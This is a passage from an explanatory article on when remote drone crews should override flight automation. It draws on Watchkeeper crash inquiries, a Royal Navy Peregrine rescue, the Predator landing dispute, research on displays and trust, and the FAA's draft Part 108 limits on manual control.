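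The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) explains that the onboard system has full authority over the flying controls. WK042's crew therefore could not ignore the airspeed and set a safe nose angle and engine power, as a pilot on board could have.

The crew might have helped by sending the aircraft out of the icy air before the speed reading went badly wrong. It is much less certain that a new altitude or route would have saved it after that, because the same software would have flown the new course using the same false speed. An operator who deeply distrusted the automation would have been right in this case, but could not have taken over from it.

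The best time to intervene may have been before take-off, because by the time a crew sees a fault in the air, earlier decisions may already have removed most of their options. *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea*, in Cambrian News, quotes an official comment that icing trials were necessary, but that those running them should first have been confident that the pressure probes worked correctly.

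The crew would also have struggled to judge how well the aircraft could cope. Janes reported Lieutenant General Felton's criticism of Watchkeeper's complexity, and he also faulted Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". If the manufacturer and the ministry did not fully understand the system, its operators could hardly have known when to rely on it.

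### A successful takeover at sea

The clearest successful intervention involved a Peregrine, a small uncrewed helicopter that the Royal Navy flew from the frigate HMS Lancaster. It had finished a two-and-a-half-hour patrol over the Gulf of Oman and was hovering autonomously at 60 feet just off the ship's stern when a computer error sent it towards the sea.

The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes how Lieutenant Commander Adrian Hill took manual control of a Peregrine by pressing three buttons in the correct order, then commanded a full climb. By his estimate, the Peregrine came within one or two feet of the water and was a quarter of a second from touching it. He flew the aircraft to a safe height and landed it on the deck by hand.

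If Hill had left the aircraft alone, it would almost certainly have been lost, because its automation was driving it down and it was already too low to recover. Hill was far from certain to save it by stepping in, but doing so was justified if it improved the aircraft's chances even slightly.

The circumstances also favoured a takeover. The operators were already in position and preparing for a manual landing, so Hill was ready to take control. The helicopter was close to the ship and could be flown manually through direct controls. If a satellite link had delayed each command by half a second, the same reactions would have come too late.

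Hill was a trained drone pilot and also an observer in crewed helicopters, where he managed the sensors and the mission but did not fly the aircraft. His years in helicopters may have helped him recognise danger quickly, but his drone training and readiness for a manual landing could explain the rescue equally well. He said nobody could train for this type of emergency and described his response as a reaction.

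The story comes from the announcement of the first flying-safety commendation of its kind for a drone operator. Navies do not usually publicise takeovers that made no difference, or that damaged an aircraft that would have recovered without them. Hill's rescue is strong evidence that manual control can be valuable when automation fails near the surface, but it doesn't show how often such takeovers succeed.

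### The American dispute over automatic landing

A dispute in the United States in 2009 seemed to allow a larger comparison of manual and automatic landing. The Air Force had qualified pilots land its Predators by hand, while the Army used automatic landing for its Shadow and Sky Warrior aircraft. John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of weapons buying, blamed the Air Force's losses partly on its failure to buy automatic landing systems.

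GCN, a government-technology publication, reported that the Air Force had lost 65 Predators in serious accidents, out of 195 acquired since 1994. The Pentagon attributed 36 per cent of these losses to human error, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

If both percentages refer to the 65 lost aircraft, human error accounted for about 23 losses and landing for about ten, so even a perfect automatic landing system would have prevented only about ten. Young expected losses to fall by 25 per cent, or about 16 of the 65, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this estimate also included other improvements to the control stations.

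Human error is also a poor measure of pilots' reluctance to use automation. A Pentagon spokesman later said that many of the errors came from problems with the ground station. GCN quoted Brigadier General Guy Walsh, an Air Force commander at Kandahar, comparing the Predator pilot's view to looking through a drinking straw. He also said the aircraft was hard to handle in strong crosswinds when it returned light, with most of its fuel gone.

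Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force in a rebuttal to Young, arguing that the service had concentrated on getting as many surveillance aircraft as possible to Iraq and Afghanistan, as the Pentagon had asked. The service was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and Reapers in the air at once. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy for it.

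The magazine also pointed to a cheaper remedy than automation. Delay in the satellite link had been a leading contributor to landing accidents when pilots in the United States landed aircraft thousands of miles away. The Air Force had reduced the problem by stationing landing crews near the runways.

The Army's system had a promising record. A ground radar tracked the aircraft and a computer steered it towards the runway. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off course, the system broke off the approach and tried again. Russ Walker, a vice-president at AAI, which made the Shadow, told GCN that the aircraft had flown more than 100,000 missions with the system, and that he could remember the system causing very few landing incidents. His recollection doesn't establish an accident rate, and the Pentagon's spokesman had no Army figures to compare with the Predator's.

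The two services also differed in more than landing equipment. The Shadow was a different aircraft that stayed within radio range of its control station, while Predator crews handed their aircraft over between satellite and local control. The Predator's record went back to 1994, so it included early aircraft and inexperienced crews. The Sky Warrior, the Army aircraft most like the Predator, was not yet ready for combat. A fair comparison would need similar aircraft flying similar missions in similar weather, with and without automatic landing.

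The dispute provides almost no evidence that pilots intervened too much. Predator pilots landed by hand because their aircraft could not land automatically. Air Force leaders may have undervalued automation because they were used to crewed flying, but their need for more patrols and the lack of a suitable system are simpler explanations.

The Air Force adopted automatic landing for the Reaper in 2021, after the aircraft's accident record had already improved, so automatic landing can explain little of the improvement.

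### Interventions that leave no accident report

Accident files alone can't show how often interventions do harm, because they leave out the flights that ended safely. In an invented example, uncrewed aircraft begin 1,000 automatic go-arounds. Crews leave 900 of them alone, and nine crash. They intervene in the other 100, and five crash. The crash rate is 5 per cent with intervention and 1 per cent without, but doing nothing might look more dangerous in the accident files because it accounts for nine of the 14 crashes.

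Even those rates would not prove that the interventions caused more crashes. Crews may step in mostly when a go-around already looks bad, and if so, more of those aircraft would have crashed anyway. WK050 is persuasive because investigators established what that aircraft would have done without the crew's intervention.

Investigators can also make a crew's choice look easier than it was. They can spend months replaying the computer's records to work out why it registered a landing in mid-air, but WK006's crew had only a few minutes between approaches and an unhelpful caution on their screens.

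The British cases also illustrate that crews often step in when something really is wrong. WK050 failed to register its landing, WK031 and WK006 registered landings that had not happened, and the Peregrine fell because of a computer error. The interventions on the Watchkeepers failed because the crews misjudged which part of the system to overrule. Simply trusting the automation more would have kept WK050 and WK006 flying, but the Peregrine would have been lost.

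The crews' backgrounds show no pattern linking cockpit experience to the decision to step in. WK050's pilot could have come from any background. WK031's crew apparently included two former RAF pilots, while WK006's had a pilot with modest crewed experience and a captain who had built his aviation career on uncrewed aircraft, but both crews chose master override in bad weather. Both were flying a type of aircraft whose software few people fully understood, and both had a control that let them suppress all of its automatic aborts at once.

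## Training, displays and limits on manual control

WK006's crew had a chance to save their aircraft a minute before it crashed, but they did not understand the caution on their screens. Better training, a clearer caution, or a control station without master override might have prevented the crash. These remedies address different causes, so an operator should find out why its pilots intervene before choosing one.

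### Training with graded failures

Grindley and colleagues recommend training to familiarise pilots with how an aircraft responds as its sensors, radio link, servos (the motors that move its control surfaces) and flight controls degrade. They propose this because some of their interviewees, particularly those from crewed aircraft, did not trust an aircraft to handle problems on its own. The training should also help with knowing too little about the system, the complaint interviewees most often linked with distrust.

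The degree of a fault matters because automation may respond differently at each stage, as it does when a link drops out. A pilot who has practised only a complete loss of link may misread the earlier stages. Grindley's team also want pilots to learn the signs of a developing problem instead of memorising specific events, since a real fault may not match any in the syllabus.

Training of this kind should correct a pilot's estimate of the chance that the aircraft recovers by itself (a). The sceptical pilot in the earlier example would have needed to watch about 25 faults before waiting seemed better than intervening. A simulator could present that many in a few days, whereas encountering them in flight could take a whole career.

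An instructor might run an exercise using an imaginary aircraft with three airspeed probes. The aircraft's computer ignores any probe that disagrees with the other two.

1. The instructor tells the trainee that one probe is about to ice up. The trainee writes down what the aircraft will do, what the screen will show, and what would justify stepping in.
2. The instructor starts the fault with the trainee's controls switched off. One speed reading drops, the computer rejects it, and the aircraft flies on normally. The trainee compares this with the prediction.
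3. On a later run, with the controls on and no warning, two probes ice up together and show the same low speed. The computer rejects the one good probe and lowers the nose to gain speed the aircraft doesn't need. The descent continues until the trainee notices that the engine power and nose angle don't fit the displayed speed, and commands a fixed power and nose angle.

Writing down a prediction makes it harder for trainees to believe afterwards that they had expected the recovery. Switching off the controls lets them see the aircraft recover without their help, which a pilot who always takes over never sees. The double failure keeps them from concluding that waiting is always right. Instructors would have to vary the order, or trainees would learn to act on the last fault of the day. The final step also works only if the aircraft accepts such a command, which WK042 did not.

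There is little direct evidence that graded-failure training would work. No study seems to have tried it on remote pilots who came from crewed aircraft and then counted their takeovers. The best support in the interviews is that pilots often linked trust with having seen the system work, sometimes after a failure. One said that thinking back over an event and why it happened had "repaired the trust in the system". The F-16 pilots' growing trust in Auto-GCAS also supports the idea, although they learned from a real system.

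A simulator behaves as its programmers think the aircraft will. If the manufacturer doesn't fully understand the aircraft, the simulated aircraft may recover smoothly from a fault that would destroy the real one, and trainees will learn to trust the automation too much.

The mix of faults in a course can also mislead trainees. In the earlier worked example, the designers had planned for nine faults in ten, and the aircraft recovered by itself 91 per cent of the time. An instructor who wants a varied course might use equal numbers of planned-for and unplanned-for faults. The simulated aircraft would then recover only 64 per cent of the time, and trainees would reasonably conclude that they should take over. A course of only successful recoveries would teach them to trust the aircraft too much. Instructors should tell trainees how common each kind of fault is in real flights, if this is known.

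### What the display should show

Training does little to help a pilot who has good judgment but can't see what is happening. Grindley's interviewees complained that they often learned of a problem only when a reading crossed a warning threshold. The researchers recommend displays that show trends before readings reach the threshold, and one interviewee already had graphs of readings over time.

If an engine is at 100 degrees, its limit is 120, and its temperature is rising by two degrees a minute, the current reading alone looks normal, but a graph with the limit marked on it shows that the pilot has about ten minutes before the engine reaches it. Marking the limit spares the pilot from having to remember it, which the researchers also recommend. But a worrying trend could tempt a pilot to step in just before the automation corrects it, so the graph would be more useful if it also marked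 the point at which the automation will act.

Pilots also need to know whether a reading is reliable. Grindley's team recommend that systems detect old or incorrect data, for example by comparing duplicate sources, and report it to the pilot. One interviewee could already tell "how healthy the data that you're getting is". A simple display would show the age of each reading and turn it grey after a few seconds. Comparing sources catches one bad sensor, but it can miss two that fail in the same way, as WK042's icy probes might have. If the system then marks a wrong speed as healthy, the pilot may be worse off than with no mark.

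The researchers want displays to help operators predict what the aircraft will do next, as well as understand what it is doing now. In the earlier example, where speed protection interrupted a descent, the display could replace the three-letter mode label with the message "Slowing down. Will resume descent at 140 knots." The pilot would then have good reason to step in if the aircraft slowed to 140 knots but kept climbing. The message would still be reliable only if the software had correct information, and it did not when WK031's control station indicated a landing.

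Sound could help pilots notice a change while they are looking elsewhere. Grindley and colleagues cite experiments in which sounds helped pilots hold a steady speed, height and bank angle without visual cues, though not as well as visual cues did. Live sound from a microphone near the engine would also let the pilot check the engine-speed sensor. Engine noise that a computer generated from that sensor's readings would go quiet whenever the sensor failed, making a false alarm more convincing. Both sounds would still depend on the radio link.

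Grindley's team found very little recent research on how different ways of showing the same information affect workload, awareness or trust during monitoring. They therefore based their display recommendations mostly on what nine pilots found difficult and on general design principles.

### The Army's test of transparent displays

More explanation can make a pilot's job harder. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simulated tasks while software estimated their workload and used the estimate to determine when automation should help. The researchers' Army laboratory had earlier studied 17 aviators' use of automation.

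Each aviator completed four sessions, one for each combination of display and handoff type. A transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, and an opaque one did not. In a voluntary handoff, the aviator chose whether to let the automation take over a task, whereas in a forced handoff the automation took over without the aviator's approval.

The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the design feature had no effect. Eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in results that the feature accounted for.

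| Outcome | Design that did better | p-value | Eta squared |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Workload | Opaque display | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| Understanding the situation and predicting what comes next | Opaque display | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| Keeping that understanding through a handoff | Voluntary handoff | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Trust | Voluntary handoff | 0.002 | 0.34 |

Transparent displays made the aviators worse at monitoring and multitasking and increased their workload, which Vogl and colleagues had expected the displays to reduce. Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). An opaque display with voluntary handoffs worked best overall, and a transparent display with forced handoffs worked worst. The researchers recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of flight.

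Their trust measure combined questionnaire answers with how much the aviators relied on the automation and how long they looked at tasks it was handling. It therefore mixes trust with reliance, and the overall result doesn't show that the aviators' attitudes changed. The researchers also count less checking of automated tasks as an improvement. That is fair if the automation is working, but if it could fail silently, checking less might be complacency.

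These results conflict with the Southampton recommendations less than they seem to. The Army aviators were busy with four tasks, and reading explanations added to their workload. A remote pilot on a long cruise has more attention to spare, and mainly needs an explanation when the aircraft does something unexpected. A display that shows explanations only when the aircraft departs from its plan would fit both sets of findings, although neither team tested one. The experiment did not use a drone control station, and it examined how automation takes over a task, which may be quite different from a pilot taking control back during a fault.

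The benefit of voluntary handoffs suggests that an aircraft should give the pilot a chance to object before it acts, if there is time. For example, it could announce a planned diversion and wait ten seconds. It can't do this when the link is lost, and in a fast emergency the delay could lead to a crash. F-16 pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS even though it acts without seeking their approval.

### Trusting as a continuing process

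Most of these proposals aim to bring a pilot's trust to the right level. Chiou and Lee (the Lee of Lee and See) questioned that aim in their review *Trusting automation* (2023). In Grindley and colleagues' summary, they argue that designers should support a process of trusting rather than try to maximise or even calibrate trust. The pilot and the automation would keep exchanging information and adjusting to each other throughout the flight.

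This idea is attractive partly because the right amount of trust changes during a flight. A pilot may be right to trust an autopilot fully at take-off but much less an hour later, once ice has blocked its speed probes. Grindley's team add that calibration sometimes doesn't matter. If the pilot and the automation tend to succeed and fail at the same things, it makes little difference which of them is in control. A pilot may also sensibly leave a task to automation that does it worse than the pilot would, to deal with something more important.

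Chiou and Lee give designers four things to work on, and the interviews contain an example of each:

- Situations, meaning the moments when trust matters most. The pilot who flew faster because of doubtful speed data, and left the rest to the automation, had recognised one.
- Semiotics, or how the system conveys information. The indication of data health is an example.
- Sequence, which covers how the automation responds as events unfold. One pilot trusted an aircraft through an engine failure because the crew had planned its fail-safe heights and knew that its parachute and airbag would deploy.
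- Strategy, which means encouraging people and automation to work together. One pilot let the automation hold the flight path to free up attention for managing the aircraft's systems.

In the first example, the pilot found a useful response between doing nothing and taking over. A control station that supports trust would give pilots more options like this, such as asking for extra speed or height, or delaying a manoeuvre until they have checked a reading.

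Grindley's team matched these examples to the four headings after the interviews, so the examples illustrate the theory but do not test it. The theory is also hard to test because there is no obvious way to score a process of trusting. Researchers could check whether pilots intervene more as an aircraft's chance of recovery falls, and less as that chance rises again. A pilot who did this would be trusting well, regardless of their answers on a questionnaire.

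### The risk of complacency

Anything that raises trust may also make pilots watch less closely. According to Grindley and colleagues, research on transparent displays commonly finds that they support trust, help with decisions and reduce the need to check, but can also make people complacent. These displays are attractive partly because they reduce checking, so designers can't easily keep that benefit without risking complacency.

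The invented figures given earlier show how the same training could help one pilot and harm another. A pilot who takes over at every fault loses 15 aircraft per 100 faults. If training persuades this pilot never to take over, losses fall to about nine, even though the pilot is now completely complacent. A pilot who already recognises the ten faults that need a takeover loses about three. If the same training makes this pilot miss half of those ten, losses rise to about six.

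An operator should measure how pilots behave before trying to change their trust in automation, and count needless and missed takeovers separately afterwards. A rise in trust alone doesn't show whether a course has reduced needless takeovers or led pilots to miss necessary ones.

Telling pilots to stay alert won't do much by itself. Interviewees said constant monitoring was tiring, and that an event would quickly bring their attention back once it had dropped. But a frozen display or a silent sensor failure may produce no event to notice. Grindley's team recommend designing procedures and equipment to prevent overload and underload, possibly with tools that maintain vigilance. Regular simulated faults that the automation can't handle would also remind pilots why they monitor it.

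### How much control to leave the pilot

Designers can also prevent needless takeovers by removing the means to take over. This works whatever the pilot believes, even when the pilot is tired or frightened, but it also prevents takeovers that would have saved the aircraft.

| Pilot's control | What the pilot can do | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual control | Fly with a stick or similar controls | A last resort when the automation steers wrongly | Allows needless takeovers and clumsy flying through a delayed link |
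| A few high-level commands | Order a new height, heading or speed, or a go-around | The pilot can avoid weather or traffic while the automation keeps the aircraft stable | Little help if the software that carries out the commands is at fault |
| No manual mode or flight commands | Watch, and perhaps end the flight | Rules out almost every needless intervention | Rules out almost every rescue |

The worked example shows roughly how bad pilots' decisions must be before removing their control saves aircraft. Taking over raises the chance of a crash from 2 to 15 per cent (13 points) in a fault the designers planned for, and lowers it from 70 to 15 per cent (55 points) in one they did not. One takeover in an unplanned-for fault therefore makes up for about four in planned-for faults. If ten of 100 faults were unplanned-for, a pilot who took over in all ten could also take over needlessly in 42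 of the other 90 and still lose slightly fewer aircraft than a pilot with no control.

On those figures, it would be a mistake to take manual control away from any pilots except very poor decision-makers. But this depends heavily on how well pilots can fly the aircraft by hand. If a slow satellite link cut their chance of saving the aircraft from 85 to 40 per cent, a good takeover would raise its chance of survival by only ten points, while a needless one would lower it by 58. Each needless takeover would cancel out almost six good ones. Manual control makes more sense for a helicopter hovering beside a ship, where the Royal Navy's Peregrine was saved, than for an aircraft on the other side of the world.

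Pilots can still over-intervene without a stick. Watchkeeper has no stick, but the pilot of WK050, a Watchkeeper aircraft, could still cut its engine during a go-around. A designer could require confirmation before the control station cuts an engine in a climb, or put an indicator beside the switch to show that the aircraft is airborne. Blocking the engine cut completely would be riskier, since the pilot may need to bring down an aircraft that is heading for people.

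High-level commands are a sensible compromise for many aircraft. For example, a new heading would have been enough for the interviewees who stepped in to avoid weather. The compromise fails in a case like WK042's, where the software was using a false airspeed. Extra commands that don't rely on the failed sensor, such as a fixed nose angle and engine power, would cover some of these faults without requiring the pilot to fly by hand.

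### What the US rules would allow

The US government has proposed high-level commands for a large class of civil drones. In August 2025 the FAA published a draft rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. These flights would be very different from Reaper missions: according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would cover flights at or below 400 feet by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their loads.

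The draft would not permit designs that rely on manual control through a stick, yoke, throttle, rudder pedals or a hobbyist's joystick controller, according to the FAA's explanation quoted in DroneXL (2025). It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands such as changes in speed, height and heading.

The person giving these commands would be a "flight coordinator", who oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. Neither the coordinator nor the operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, would need an FAA pilot certificate. The coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience on the same make and model in the previous 12 months. Five hours of ordinary flying would probably include no serious fault, so coordinators would depend on their employers' training to learn how the aircraft handles one. Some aircraft might not need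 a coordinator, if the manufacturer's instructions did not call for one and the FAA agreed.

The FAA says the pilot's role has shrunk because the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. The draft would prevent some needless takeovers, but none of the passages DroneXL quotes mentions them, so it is poor evidence that regulators consider them a serious problem.

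Many operators objected because they feared losing human intervention as a safety backstop and having to ground operations that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments. The first complaint is slightly overstated, because a coordinator could still order a turn or a climb. The second is harder to answer, because inspections, security patrols and emergency flights often switch between automated and manual flight, as DJI's *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let’s Make Sure It Works For Everyone* (2025) points out. DJI has a strong commercial interest in changing the rule, since it makes drones that people fly by hand and the draft would also exclude them for being foreign-made.

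A counter-proposal on DroneXL (2025) would keep most of the draft but add a category for low-risk flights. A certificated remote pilot would be responsible for each flight, and would fly by hand or supervise a simple programmed route. People who have practised manual control could still use it, even when it isn't needed. Neither side of the dispute has offered figures on how often pilots use manual control needlessly.

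The limits on manual control remain a proposal, and nobody outside the government yet knows which side has prevailed. The FAA sent its final rule to White House regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had reopened public comments in January, but only on how aircraft broadcast their positions and which of them must give way.

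### Whether to select for crewed experience

Part 108 would let drone operators hire people who have never flown. *Flying* reports that groups representing crewed pilots object to what they see as relaxed training and oversight. These groups have a direct interest because their members would share the sky with the drones.

The evidence doesn't support requiring long cockpit experience for every remote pilot. In the Predator experiments, some flying experience helped with basic handling, but the benefit levelled off early. Handling skill is even less useful to operators whose aircraft accept only high-level commands. Knowledge of weather, airspace and aircraft systems still matters, and ground courses can teach at least some of it.

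Rejecting applicants because they have flown crewed aircraft would be harder to defend. The case for it rests on Grindley's interviews and survey, which did not count needless takeovers. Individuals also differ too much for the rule to work well. Suppose the real gap in perceived trustworthiness between pilots with and without cockpit experience is as large as nine-tenths of a standard deviation. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen pilot with cockpit experience would still give a higher rating than a randomly chosen pilot without it about one time in four.

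Choosing people by their trust scores has the same weakness as choosing them by their logbooks, because the Army aviators' trust did not predict how much they used automation. Applicants could also guess which answers an employer wanted. Grindley and colleagues say their proposed research into personality and trust could matter for selection, but employers have no findings to use yet.

Using training to offset differences in experience looks like the best policy, partly because it would do little harm if the worry about crewed-aircraft pilots is wrong. Those pilots could spend more time watching recoveries with their controls switched off, and beginners could spend more on weather and aircraft systems. An operator could assign these exercises based on how each person handles a set of simulated faults, whatever their background.

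Simulated faults could also help to choose between applicants, but only roughly. Someone who makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 13 to 19 on a test of 20 faults. A test that short can identify people who take over almost every time or almost never, but it can't reliably rank the rest.
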